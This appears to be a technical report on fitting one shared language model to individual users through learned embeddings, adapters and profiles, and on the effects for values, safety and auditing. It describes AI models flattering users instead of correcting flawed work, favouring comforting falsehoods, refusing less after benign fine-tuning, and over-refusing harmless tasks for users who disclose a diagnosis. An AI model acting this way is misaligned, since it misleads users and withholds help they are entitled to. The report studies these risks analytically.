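# Conditioning One Shared Model on Learned User Embeddings: Effects on Values, Safety and Auditing

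## Three ways to fit one model to many users

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A company normally trains one set of weights and serves it to everybody. Personalization makes the answers differ between users, so one user may get shorter answers and another more technical ones. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems that keep a memory of the user between sessions.

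A developer can fit a shared model to each user in three ways. It can learn a list of numbers for each user and feed that list to the model along with the question, train separate weights for each user, or describe the user in ordinary words in the text the model reads before answering. All three can make answers fit the user better. They may also have unintended effects, such as changing which requests the model refuses, and these effects are much easier to check for with some methods than with others. Researchers have measured such effects mostly for written descriptions and retrained weights, and seldom for learned lists of numbers, so a result from one method is weak evidence about another.

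*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper whose methods were used to train early ChatGPT, reported that the people labeling its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. It concluded that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and already suggested models that developers could condition on a group's preferences, or easily fine-tune or prompt to represent that group.

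### From choices to a reward

Training on human feedback usually begins with preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the user preferred. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject why people are asked to choose between answers rather than write example answers. They can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they can't yet write it themselves.

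The RLHF Book, a textbook, gives two example replies to someone who writes that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells them they'll be fine and to practice a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other sympathizes, suggests a single run-through and says it's okay to rest. Suppose a user, Ruth, picks the first reply and keeps picking short, blunt answers whenever she has a choice.

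A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a user prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is largest when the rejected answer scores far above the chosen one.

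According to Lambert, the single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the labeler's culture and the interface they happened to use. Ruth's label doesn't record whether she chose the curt reply because it was short, because it was harsh, or because she thought it was better advice.

The reward model then trains the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this yields text that scores well and isn't good, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

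average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over possible answers. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for the optimum, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to total one. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

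Ruth's labels are pooled with everyone else's, and where users disagree, a single reward can learn only how their preferences split. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of labelers like direct answers and 40% want caveats. The trained model will be direct with all of them.

### What an embedding is

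Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, handled users who disagree long before language models did. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes a standard method that gives every user and every film a vector, a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers. The system predicts how far a user's rating will depart from the film's average by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product).

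Their illustration has two axes, one from films aimed at women to films aimed at men, the other from serious to escapist. A fictitious user, Gus, likes escapist films aimed at men. Suppose his embedding, the pair of numbers that describes his taste on these axes, is (0.8, 1.0). This number pair and the ones below are invented. If *Dumb and Dumber* is at (0.7, 1.2), the model predicts that Gus will rate it 0.8 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.76 stars above its average. For *The Color Purple*, at (−1.0, −0.9), it predicts 1.7 stars below the film's average. For *Braveheart*, a serious film aimed at men, at (1.0, −0.8), it predicts exactly the film's average.

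The system learns those numbers from ratings. It starts with arbitrary values, predicts a known rating, and adjusts the user's vector and the film's vector to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings that ended in 2009, supplied about 100 million ratings by 480,000 customers. Koren and colleagues reported that their winning entries blended more than a hundred sets of predictions, most of them from models of this kind. Some of the learned axes were easy to name, such as one that ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, but the method can also produce axes that no one can interpret.

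Two more details carry over to language models. First, the system separates what is common from what is personal. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and a user called Joe rates films 0.3 below average, then the estimate for Joe is 3.9 before accounting for his particular tastes. Second, the system has a cold-start problem because it can't learn a vector for a new user who hasn't rated anything.

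A user embedding in a language model is the same sort of object, but the model produces a whole text instead of a single rating. Gus's rating is predicted by multiplying his embedding by the film's, a calculation anyone can follow by hand. Ruth's embedding would pass through dozens of layers and mix with her question along the way, so even someone who knew what each axis represented would have trouble predicting the answer.

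### Where the user's information enters

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, sort methods by the form in which a system represents the user's preferences. Their scheme includes vectors, trainable weights and prompt text, plus a looser category of workflows that string several models and databases together. For Ruth the choice looks like this:

| Method | Stored for Ruth | What differs when the model answers her | What she could read |
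|---|---|---|---|
| User embedding | From eight numbers to tens of thousands | An extra input; the weights are everyone's | Numbers without labels |
| Per-user fine-tuning | An adapter, often millions of numbers | The weights | Numbers without labels |
| User profile | A few sentences | The text ahead of her question | All of it, if the provider shows it |

One way is to give the model an embedding of the user. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a vector before doing anything else. Li and colleagues put ten extra vectors that represent the user in front of those. Ruth's vectors consist of a generic embedding plus an offset. Training fits the generic embedding to everyone's pooled feedback and learns the offset from her own preference pairs. A user who has given no feedback yet gets the generic embedding alone, which is one solution to the cold-start problem.

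Li and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences. They took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and relabeled their choices so that three always chose the shorter summary and seven always chose the longer. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and under the Bradley-Terry formula it is one, because always picking the shorter text implies an infinitely strong preference for brevity, which an empty summary satisfies best. A real user who likes short summaries would be less pleased, because the model extrapolated her preference beyond anything she had chosen.

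In another of their experiments, one user wanted concise answers and another wanted unfriendly ones, and each had an embedding. GPT-4, acting as judge on 50 instructions, compared the embedding model's answers with those of a model that had the same preference stated in its prompt. It chose the embedding model's answers in 90% of comparisons for the concise preference and 76% for the unfriendly one. The comparison somewhat favored the embedding model, since the prompted model had not gone through preference training.

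Per-user fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Copying the whole model for each user would cost far too much, so developers keep the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where the original model multiplies by a large matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 W has nearly 17 million entries. With an inner width of 16, B and A together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training on Ruth's history sets the values of her B and A matrices at many places in the network, and the system loads them when she logs on.

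Over half of a private adapter like Ruth's can be material that other users' adapters also contain. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, trained adapters for separate users and looked for common structure. They found that 32 directions learned from one group of users, 0.8% of those available, captured between 54% and 68% of the change in other users' adapters. Random directions captured less than 1%. The private adapters they tested had 4.19 million numbers per user, or about 8 terabytes for a million users at two bytes per number. Their own system, which is between an adapter and an embedding, keeps a shared bank of weight changes and trains only eight numbers for each user. It outperformed the private adapters on all six tasks, but the metrics measured only accuracy or closeness to a reference text, not safety.

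The profile needs no training. Chat models read a conversation as one stream of text, with markers showing who is speaking. The stream can open with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider that the user normally does not see. The RLHF Book gives the example of telling a chatbot to talk like a pirate. For Ruth, the provider adds "This user likes short, blunt answers" and can delete the line a minute later. The drawbacks, according to Gârbacea, are that a long history has to be summarized to fit and that prompt text steers surface behavior better than it reshapes reasoning. Someone also has to put the preference into words, and Ruth may never have noticed that reassurance is what she dislikes.

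### Three tests

Value consistency means that the model applies the same standards of honesty, harm and fairness to every user, whatever else it adapts. One test is whether Ruth and a user who likes long, gentle answers get the same verdict and warning when they ask if they can safely take double the labeled dose of a painkiller. Ruth's answer can be eight words long, but it must still include both.

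Gârbacea bases the limits of personalization on who is affected. Style, tone, length and technical level mostly affect the reader, so a system may adapt them freely. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties should stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between, and she would allow personalization there with safeguards. Guan and colleagues also put universal values first and let preferences operate within them, but one of their own examples shows that the boundary is unclear. When two users ask what happens after death, one receives an account of brain activity ceasing and the other an assurance from scripture. Guan and colleagues present both as honest answers fitted to the listener, but a stricter reader would say the second answer was held to a different standard of evidence.

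Safety leakage is an unintended change in safety behavior, and it can happen within one user or between users. Within one user, it happens when learning the user's tastes also changes what the model refuses. For example, if Ruth has labeled fifty pairs, all about tone and length, and the model no longer refuses her the same requests as before, that is leakage within one user.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 138 fine-tuning runs on harmless data, most of them using LoRA and only 1,600 examples. In 84 of the runs, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The training data imitated a business customer's data rather than one person's, so the runs show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but not how much a private adapter would weaken them.

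A user profile can also change behavior it wasn't meant to affect, sometimes by making the model more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested models with a short biography of the user that either mentioned a mental health condition or didn't. When the condition was mentioned, most models refused more of the harmful tasks, but several also refused more of the harmless ones, so a person who discloses a diagnosis may lose help with something ordinary. When the request came with a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat refusals, the effect varied by model and for some gave no protection.

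One user's feedback can affect another user's answers through whatever parts of the model they share. With user embeddings, everyone's feedback trains the shared weights and the generic embedding. If several thousand other people reward the model for naming a drug dose without asking what else they take, Ruth's next answer about a dose could change, even though she has never rated such an answer. An adapter fitted only to Ruth's data, or a profile describing only Ruth, prevents this unless the provider also retrains the underlying model on pooled feedback.

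Auditability is how far an outsider, the developer or the user can inspect what the system stores and test what it does. For example, if Ruth gets a four-word reply to a question about chest pain, an auditable system would let someone outside the company find out which stored information made the reply so short, and rerun the question with and without that information. Gârbacea argues that fixed common bounds would give auditors a single thing to examine, in reply to the standard objection that a personalized system has none because it behaves differently for each user. She adds that today's unpersonalized systems are inconsistent anyway. She also wants preference models that people can read, in place of black-box user embeddings.

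However, an auditor can learn only part of what they need by reading a user's description. The biographies in the refusal experiments were in plain English, but no one could have predicted from the sentence about mental health which models would start refusing harmless tasks. The researchers had to run the tasks and count the refusals to find out.

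## How a user embedding is learned and fed to the model

Developers have built user embeddings in several ways. Some systems store an embedding for each user in a table and give it to the language model. Others use a small network to compute the embedding from a few of the user's choices. A third kind stores a short list of weights for each user and uses it only to score answers. The choice of design affects how many comparisons Ruth has to make before the system adapts to her, and what a user who has made none will get.

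### A table of vectors

P-RLHF, the system Li and colleagues built, puts ten vectors in front of a question. Each is as long as the model's word vectors, which have 4,096 numbers in the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The language model therefore processes them like ten extra words before the question, although they don't have to match any real words. Such an input is usually called a soft prompt. If Ruth has also written something about herself, P-RLHF adds the word vectors of that text after the ten, so it can combine a user embedding with a user profile.

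The table comes in two forms. The individual form stores an offset for each user, which P-RLHF adds to the generic embedding. The cluster form learns K sets of vectors that all users share, and stores only the proportions in which to mix them for Ruth:

Ruth's vectors = w₁ × cluster 1 + w₂ × cluster 2 + … + w_K × cluster K

Clusters take less space than a separate offset for each user. An offset of ten vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, takes 40,960 numbers, so 1,500 users need about 61 million. Ten clusters take 409,600 numbers, and the mixing weights for 1,500 users add 15,000.

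| Form of the table | Numbers stored for 1,500 users | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| An offset for each user | 61.4 million | 41 billion |
| 100 clusters plus mixing weights | 4.2 million | 104 million |
| 10 clusters plus mixing weights | 0.42 million | 10.4 million |

Even the individual form uses far fewer numbers per user than separate adapters do. The private adapters that Sui and colleagues tested had about a hundred times as many.

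A table with too few clusters can fail to separate users who disagree. In the simulated test with short and long summaries, a table with five clusters predicted 91% of the users' choices, as many as individual offsets did. A table with two clusters predicted 73% overall and 51%, no better than chance, for the three users who wanted short summaries. Two clusters should have been enough in principle, since the data contained only two tastes, but training didn't separate them.

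### Training the table and the model together

P-RLHF needs no separate reward model. The reason lies in the formula for the optimum of ordinary training, which multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). Solving it for r gives

r = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can therefore fit the language model's own probabilities to the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

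Take a pair that Ruth has labeled, and let m be the implied reward of the answer she chose minus that of the answer she rejected. P-RLHF computes m twice, once with Ruth's vectors in front of the prompt and once with the generic embedding there instead. Training minimizes the average, over all users' pairs, of

loss = −α × log sigmoid(m with Ruth's vectors) − (1 − α) × log sigmoid(m with the generic embedding)

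The user-specific term rewards the model for predicting Ruth's choice when it is given her identity, and the user-agnostic term rewards the same prediction on the same pair without her identity. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. Li and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

Suppose β is 0.5 and, for the pair about the presentation, Ruth's vectors make the curt reply 20 times as likely as in the starting model and the sympathetic reply one-twentieth as likely. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so m is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3, and −log sigmoid(3) is 0.05. If the generic embedding hasn't changed either probability, its m is 0 and −log sigmoid(0) is 0.69. At α = 0.5 the loss is 0.37. Training could lower it further by making curt replies more likely under the generic embedding too, but training on users who picked the sympathetic reply makes curt replies less likely.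 The generic embedding therefore settles near the majority's taste, and the offsets capture how individual users differ from it.

Setting α to 1 removes the user-agnostic term from the loss. When Li and colleagues did this, accuracy for the users in the table rose from 91% to 94%, but accuracy with the generic embedding swung widely during training. The generic embedding was still changing, since it is a component of every user's vectors, but the loss no longer measured how well it performed by itself. A developer who cares only about scores for existing users could easily choose this setting, which would make accuracy less reliable for new users.

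### What the table achieved

Ordinary DPO, which trains one model for everybody, correctly predicted 59% of the ten simulated users' choices on held-out pairs, while P-RLHF predicted 91%. For the three users who wanted short summaries, DPO predicted only 25%, because it had learned the majority's preference and applied it to them. P-RLHF's higher accuracy shows that its language model was using the user vectors. This result relied on about 2,300 training comparisons from each user, far more than Ruth is likely to make.

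For people outside the ten, P-RLHF used the generic embedding and did no better than ordinary DPO. Both methods predicted 55% of these people's choices and wrote them long summaries. A newcomer who likes short answers gets what the majority likes until the developer adds an entry for that person to the table, which requires labeled pairs and more training. A written description can help in the meantime, since P-RLHF can place it after the generic embedding.

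Li and colleagues took the concise and unfriendly users in their other experiment from P-SOUPS, a dataset with six users. Each "user" is a written instruction, such as to prefer answers that a child could understand or answers that only a doctoral student could. GPT-4 labeled between 8,000 and 9,400 comparisons for each instruction. On average, P-RLHF's answers beat ordinary DPO's in 91% of comparisons. Against the model with the preference in its prompt, they won 70% on average, a lower rate than for the concise and unfriendly users, and only 48% for the user who wanted very informative answers. GPT-4 also judged the answers, so these win rates measure how well P-RLHF learned GPT-4's reading of the six instructions.

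The PRISM dataset is closer to real use. It contains about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with various language models, along with their ratings and descriptions of themselves. On this dataset, P-RLHF won 64% of comparisons against ordinary DPO when it used individual offsets, 62% when it used ten clusters and 66% when it used a hundred. Both methods had access to the users' written descriptions, so any advantage should come from the user vectors.

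The test covered only 76 samples from 20 people, though, so each of those percentages has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too large to rank the three versions. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons by playing the part of the user. Ten of the 20 people were not in the training data and so had only the generic embedding, and the win rates pool them with the others. A version with ten clusters and no written descriptions won 51% on the same 20 people and 65% on a larger sample of 70. That gap suggests that 76 comparisons are too few to give a reliable win rate.

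### Computing the vector from a user's history

An embedding table has no row for a user who joins after training. An encoder, a network that turns a user's data into a vector, can produce an embedding for a new user as soon as it has some of their data.

Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues (2024), in *User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting*, built a user embedding model at Google for film histories. For each film a person has rated, the system encodes the title and genre, the description and the person's rating as numbers. A small network converts these into one vector per film, and the vectors go in front of the prompt, as in P-RLHF. The language model's task is to name the genres the person likes.

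In the larger of the two models tested, 50 films given as vectors produced an F1 score of 0.38, and 100 films produced 0.44. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed genres and wrongly named ones. An ordinary text prompt with five films scored 0.26, but a model designed for long inputs, given 50 films as text, scored 0.56. That text version needed about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and four times the training time, but the vectors lost a good part of the information in the text. All the models had under a billion parameters, and the task was only to name genres, so the size of the loss may differ in a modern assistant.

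Variational Preference Learning, or VPL, computes the vector from preference pairs instead (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*). A language model first turns each prompt and answer into a vector. An encoder combines the vectors for the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, and an attention layer then combines Ruth's pairs, learning how much weight to give each. The output is a mean and a variance for every coordinate of a hidden vector z. These define a distribution over the vectors that could represent Ruth, and a large variance means that her pairs leave her taste uncertain. The system draws z from this distribution and gives it to the reward model, which scores an answer using both the text and z.

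Training maximizes

average of log sigmoid(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − β × KL(Ruth's cloud, standard cloud)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, with a reward that now depends on z. It pushes the encoder to put whatever helps to predict Ruth's choices into the vector. The second term is a penalty on the distance between Ruth's cloud and a standard one that has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The distance is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, though β here is a different setting from the one in DPO. For each coordinate it equals

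½ × (mean² + variance − 1 − log variance)

A coordinate with mean 2 and variance 0.25 costs 2.3, and one with mean 0 and variance 1 costs nothing.

Without the penalty, the encoder could give each training user a small cloud far from the others. A new user's z might then fall in the empty space between clouds, where the reward model has had no training. The penalty keeps the clouds close together and overlapping, so a new user's z is likely to resemble those the reward model was trained on.

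A new user therefore needs no retraining. Poddar and colleagues imagine a short survey of two to eight questions from a fixed set, after which the encoder produces the user's vector at once. They also simulated careless answers by reversing some of the labels. VPL still predicted choices better than a single shared reward when a quarter of the survey labels were wrong. When half were wrong, the two did equally well, as expected, because such labels carry no information about the user.

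In their language tests, Poddar and colleagues simulated users who each cared about one quality of an answer. With two types of user, VPL predicted 75% of choices, while a single reward model shared by all users predicted 50%. With four types, including one that ranked answers by honesty, the figures were 61% and 53%. The tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and excluded pairs of answers on which all users agreed. They measured only how well the reward model predicted choices, and didn't use it to train a language model.

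A user's reward also has no natural scale. If Ruth picks the shorter answer every time, a reward gap of 5 explains her choices almost as well as a gap of 50. Because the trained model's probabilities depend on e^(r/β), the larger gap would change its behavior far more. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales. They replaced the raw reward with a number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that the user would prefer an answer to others in the data, and tested this on simulated robot tasks.

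Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *From Correctness to Preference*, for agents that plan and use tools. Their method keeps a running average and spread of each user's personal rewards and measures new rewards against them. It scores general task quality separately and adds the two results, so that a user with unusually large rewards doesn't dominate training.

### When the model ignores the vector

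VPL's training can fail through posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same standard distribution for every user. The "posterior" is the distribution that the encoder produces after seeing a user's pairs. Collapse reduces the penalty in VPL's objective to zero, but it leaves z with no information about the user. The reward model can still predict many choices from the text of the answers, because users agree on a lot.

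Kim and Kim (2026) report in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often ends up with a reward model that doesn't use z. They suggest two causes. First, real preferences are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to predict without it. Second, the reward model also sees the whole prompt and answer, which is enough for a fairly good prediction. In the failed runs, the encoder's output carried some information at first, then drifted toward mean 0 and variance 1.

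Their swap test detects this. It exchanges the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's pairs, which creates an imaginary person with exactly opposite taste. Ruth's opposite would have picked the sympathetic reply every time Ruth picked the blunt one. In a run that worked, the means changed sign and the variances stayed the same, so the opposite person's cloud was a mirror image of the original. In a collapsed run nothing changed, which means the encoder gave Ruth and her opposite the same vector.

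The example came from a toy dataset about pets, in which two types of user disagree only about cats and dogs. VPL predicted nearly all the choices with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, which passed the test, and 75% with an eight-billion-parameter one, which failed. A stronger model can therefore make collapse more likely, perhaps because it predicts choices better without z.

A second measure counts active units, the coordinates of z whose mean varies noticeably from user to user. If the count is zero, the encoder gives every user nearly the same embedding. Kim and Kim trained VPL with both Llama models at three penalty strengths, on versions of the two-type and four-type data that Poddar and colleagues introduced. The table gives the range across these runs, alongside results for one shared reward and for Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), Kim and Kim's own method.

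| Data | Method | Active units | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of user | One shared reward | – | 62.3–62.6% |
| | VPL | 0–91% | 62.0–62.7% |
| | SPL | 70–97% | 62.6–63.7% |
| Four types of user | One shared reward | – | 57.1–57.4% |
| | VPL | 0% in every run | 56.9–57.3% |
| | SPL | 77–96% | 61.5–62.5% |

On the four-type data, VPL had no active units at any setting, and it predicted choices no better than one shared reward. A company running such a system would collect preference pairs and store a vector for each user, but would score answers identically for all users. Anyone who tested it for differences in safety behavior between users would find none, and could wrongly conclude that user embeddings are safe.

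The two-type results show that active units aren't enough either. In some runs about 90% of VPL's coordinates were active, yet it was no more accurate than the shared reward. The vectors differed between users but didn't help predict their choices. A developer should therefore look at both measures.

SPL builds the swap test into training. It computes the encoder's output for each user and for that user's opposite, and adds a penalty unless the means point in opposite directions and the variances match. An encoder that gives everyone the same output can't avoid the penalty. SPL also transforms the distribution of z so that it can take more complicated shapes than a bell curve, and lets the reward model rely on z more when the user's signal is strong. SPL took about 2% more computing time to train than VPL. It gained about five points on the four-type data and about one on the two-type data.

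These findings differ from the original ones, in which VPL beat a shared reward by eight points with four types of user and by 25 with two. The two teams used different language models, and the shared reward scored 53% in the older four-type test and 57% in the newer one. The older result may well be right for GPT-2, but it doesn't hold for the Llama models, which are closer to what a company would use now.

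### A short list of weights

Reward factorization applies the method behind film recommendations to rewards. It learns a handful of shared reward functions, and each user is a list of weights on them:

r(Ruth, answer) = λ₁ × φ₁(answer) + λ₂ × φ₂(answer) + … + λ_J × φ_J(answer)

Here the φs are the shared functions and the λs are Ruth's weights. Suppose there are two functions, one measuring brevity and the other warmth. The curt reply about the presentation scores (0.9, 0.1) on them and the sympathetic one (0.2, 0.9). If Ruth's weights are (2, −1), her rewards are 1.7 and −0.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 90% chance that she picks the curt reply. For a user with weights (0.5, 2), the rewards are 0.65 and 1.9, and the chance is 22%. These numbers are invented, and learned functions may not have meanings as clear as brevity and warmth.

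Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. Learning the functions and weights together is unstable because they multiply each other, and training can end with uninformative user vectors. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore arrange the known choices in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and use a standard factorization of that grid to set the starting values of the functions and weights. Many solutions also fit equally well, since doubling every function and halving every weight, for example, leaves all the rewards unchanged. A penalty on large weights limits the sizes, but a number in Ruth's list still has no meaning apart from the functions learned with it.

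Adding a new user is easy because the functions stay fixed and only a few weights have to be fitted to the person's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. PReF also selects which pairs of answers to show the person, picking those for which the weights that are still plausible give the most different predictions. With this method, 15 choices were as informative as more than 40 choices on random pairs.

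LoRe, developed at Meta and two universities (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), differs from PReF mainly in that its weights can't be negative and must add up to one. PReF can give Ruth a weight of −1 on warmth, but LoRe would need a separate function that favors coldness. However, the rule limits the problem of scale, because no user's reward gap can be larger than the largest gap among the shared functions.

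Both systems use the weights to compute the reward, so the language model need not read them. PReF's simplest method is to have an unchanged language model write several answers and then pick the one with the highest reward for that user. The candidates don't depend on Ruth's weights, so if all of them warn against doubling the dose of a painkiller, the one she sees will too. P-RLHF doesn't have this limit, because its vectors change the probability of every word. The weights can also be used in ways that affect the text more directly. LoRe, for example, suggests training one language model for each shared function and combining the models according to the user's weights.

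The best evidence from real people comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two answers per prompt. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was fitted to the volunteer, who didn't know which was which. Volunteers chose the fitted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The paper's abstract gives the number of responses PReF needs as ten, but this study used 15. The study also didn't test answers fitted to the volunteers' average taste, so part of the 67% may come from preferences that most of them shared.

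Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with system prompts that people in the PRISM dataset had written for themselves. Answers guided by those prompts beat unpersonalized answers 62% of the time, and PReF's beat unpersonalized answers 77% of the time after five choices and 80% after ten. PReF needs different people to judge the same answers, which rarely happens in PRISM, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the participants and supply the missing labels. A language model that plays a person from a description is probably more consistent than the person, so its preferences are probably easier to learn.

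### Whether real users differ enough to learn from

All of these designs borrow information across users, which works only if the users differ in useful ways. Kang (2026) proves a version of this for factorized rewards in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. A simple learning method's total error stays bounded, however long it runs, if the users' weight lists together cover every direction in which changing the shared functions would change some user's best answer. Otherwise, the total error keeps growing at least logarithmically. The proof assumes that each user's best answer is better than the next by some minimum amount, which isn't true of real users who find their top two answers about equal.

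If nobody in the training population cares whether an answer is warm, their choices carry no information about which answers are warm, and the functions learned from those choices can't distinguish warm answers from others. A later user who does care can't get a warm assistant by adjusting the weights on those functions.

Kang also notes that published comparisons conflict, with some finding that a single shared reward does as well as personalized ones. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds one of the more careful comparisons with this result. It used the original human choices of 1,287 PRISM participants and repeated every test on 20 random divisions of the users. With only about six conversations per participant, neither VPL nor LoRe gained anything from knowing who the user was. VPL predicted 64.3% of choices and LoRe 63.0%, compared with 64.4% for one shared reward.

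Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, reached 65.3%. It is a form of reward factorization that trains the starting weights as well as the functions, so that one small adjustment is enough to fit a new user. The starting weights serve as a generic embedding, but they are trained to adapt well, whereas P-RLHF trains its generic embedding to work well without adaptation. Some of the lead came from using features from a newer pretrained model. With the older features that the shared reward used, the method scored 64.9%, half a point ahead.

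More feedback helped a little. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 labeled pairs from each training user, the shared reward predicted 67.8% of choices, LoRe 68.3% and Meta Reward Modeling 68.8% with the older features. These gains are far smaller than P-RLHF's 32 points on the same kind of data, but P-RLHF's users were simulated, followed one rule without exception and supplied thousands of labels.

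Cai and colleagues gave more weight in training to users whose choices were harder to predict, and reported results separately for the users their method served worst. The method still predicted only about 38% of choices correctly for the bottom tenth of PRISM users, which is worse than guessing. Some of that is bad luck, because each person had only about three conversations in the test, so a few wrong predictions were enough to put someone in the bottom tenth. Removing the extra weight lowered the figure by less than one percentage point.

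## Which values and safety behavior a user embedding can change

Developers build user embeddings to capture taste, such as Ruth's preference for short answers. But training fits the embedding to her choices regardless of why she made them, and people also choose answers because they are flattering, reassuring or permissive. Honesty and refusals will stay the same for every user only if something in the training keeps them the same.

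### What the shared part learns

P-RLHF builds each user's vectors from a generic embedding and a personal offset. Li and colleagues interpret the generic embedding as representing what users have in common on topics like factuality and safety. If that were right, the offsets would affect only style, and everyone would get the same facts and the same refusals.

However, the loss's user-agnostic term ties the generic embedding to users' pooled preferences on every topic alike. If most users chose replies that praised their business plans, the generic embedding would make the model praise business plans, and a user who wanted criticism would need an offset to get it.

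Li and colleagues prove a lemma about what a single reward does when people disagree. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, one direct and one full of caveats, and 60 choose the direct one. If the reward model is free to give any scores, its training loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the observed share:

sigmoid(r(direct) − r(caveats)) = 60/100

This gives the direct answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Li and colleagues call this majority voting, because the answer with more votes gets the higher reward for every user. Training the language model on that reward can enlarge the majority. If the two answers start equally likely, the model gives the direct one 60% of the time when β is 1, 69% when β is 0.5 and 98% when β is 0.1.

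A further lemma shows that the pooled prediction is always less accurate for the smaller group. Suppose 70% of users prefer long answers with probability 0.9, and the other 30% do so with probability 0.1. The pooled prediction is 0.66, which is off by 0.24 for the majority and by 0.56 for the minority. If the majority grows to 90% of users, the errors become 0.08 and 0.72.

With more than two answers, one score per answer can't always match every vote. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) applies an earlier theorem to this case. If people compare all pairs equally often and there is enough data, the learned reward ranks answers by Borda count, their average share of the vote against the alternatives. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40, so its average share is 60%. B gets 40% against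 A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. A large minority can therefore sometimes block an answer it ranks last.

A single reward gives value consistency in the sense that it applies the same standard to everyone, but that standard comes from labelers' votes, which don't show how much is at stake for each labeler. Poddar and colleagues point out that a majority's weak preference can prevail even when the outcome would severely disadvantage a minority. Similarly, if 60% of labelers prefer a comforting falsehood to a correction on a question of fact, the shared reward favors the falsehood.

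The starting model also limits what a user embedding can change. DPO measures changes against this model, which is the same for all users, so if it already refuses a request, refusal is the baseline for every user. But DPO makes this comparison only for answers in the preference pairs. For a prompt unlike any in the data, the loss has no term that would keep the answer from changing.

### When agreeableness outweighs a correction

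Suppose a user shows the model an essay with a broken argument. One possible answer points out the flaw and another praises the essay. The part of the reward that all users share favors the correcting answer by 1 point. This user also has a weight w on agreeableness, which counts against the correction:

r(correcting) − r(flattering) = 1 − w

If the two answers start out equally likely, training makes the correcting answer e^((1 − w)/β) times as likely as the flattering one. With β at 0.5 and w at 0.2, the ratio is e^1.6, or about 5 to 1, so the user gets the correction 83% of the time. With w at 2, the ratio is e^(−2), and the user gets the correction 12% of the time. The table adds two users with values of w between these and shows how often each user would pick the correction under the Bradley-Terry formula. All the numbers are invented.

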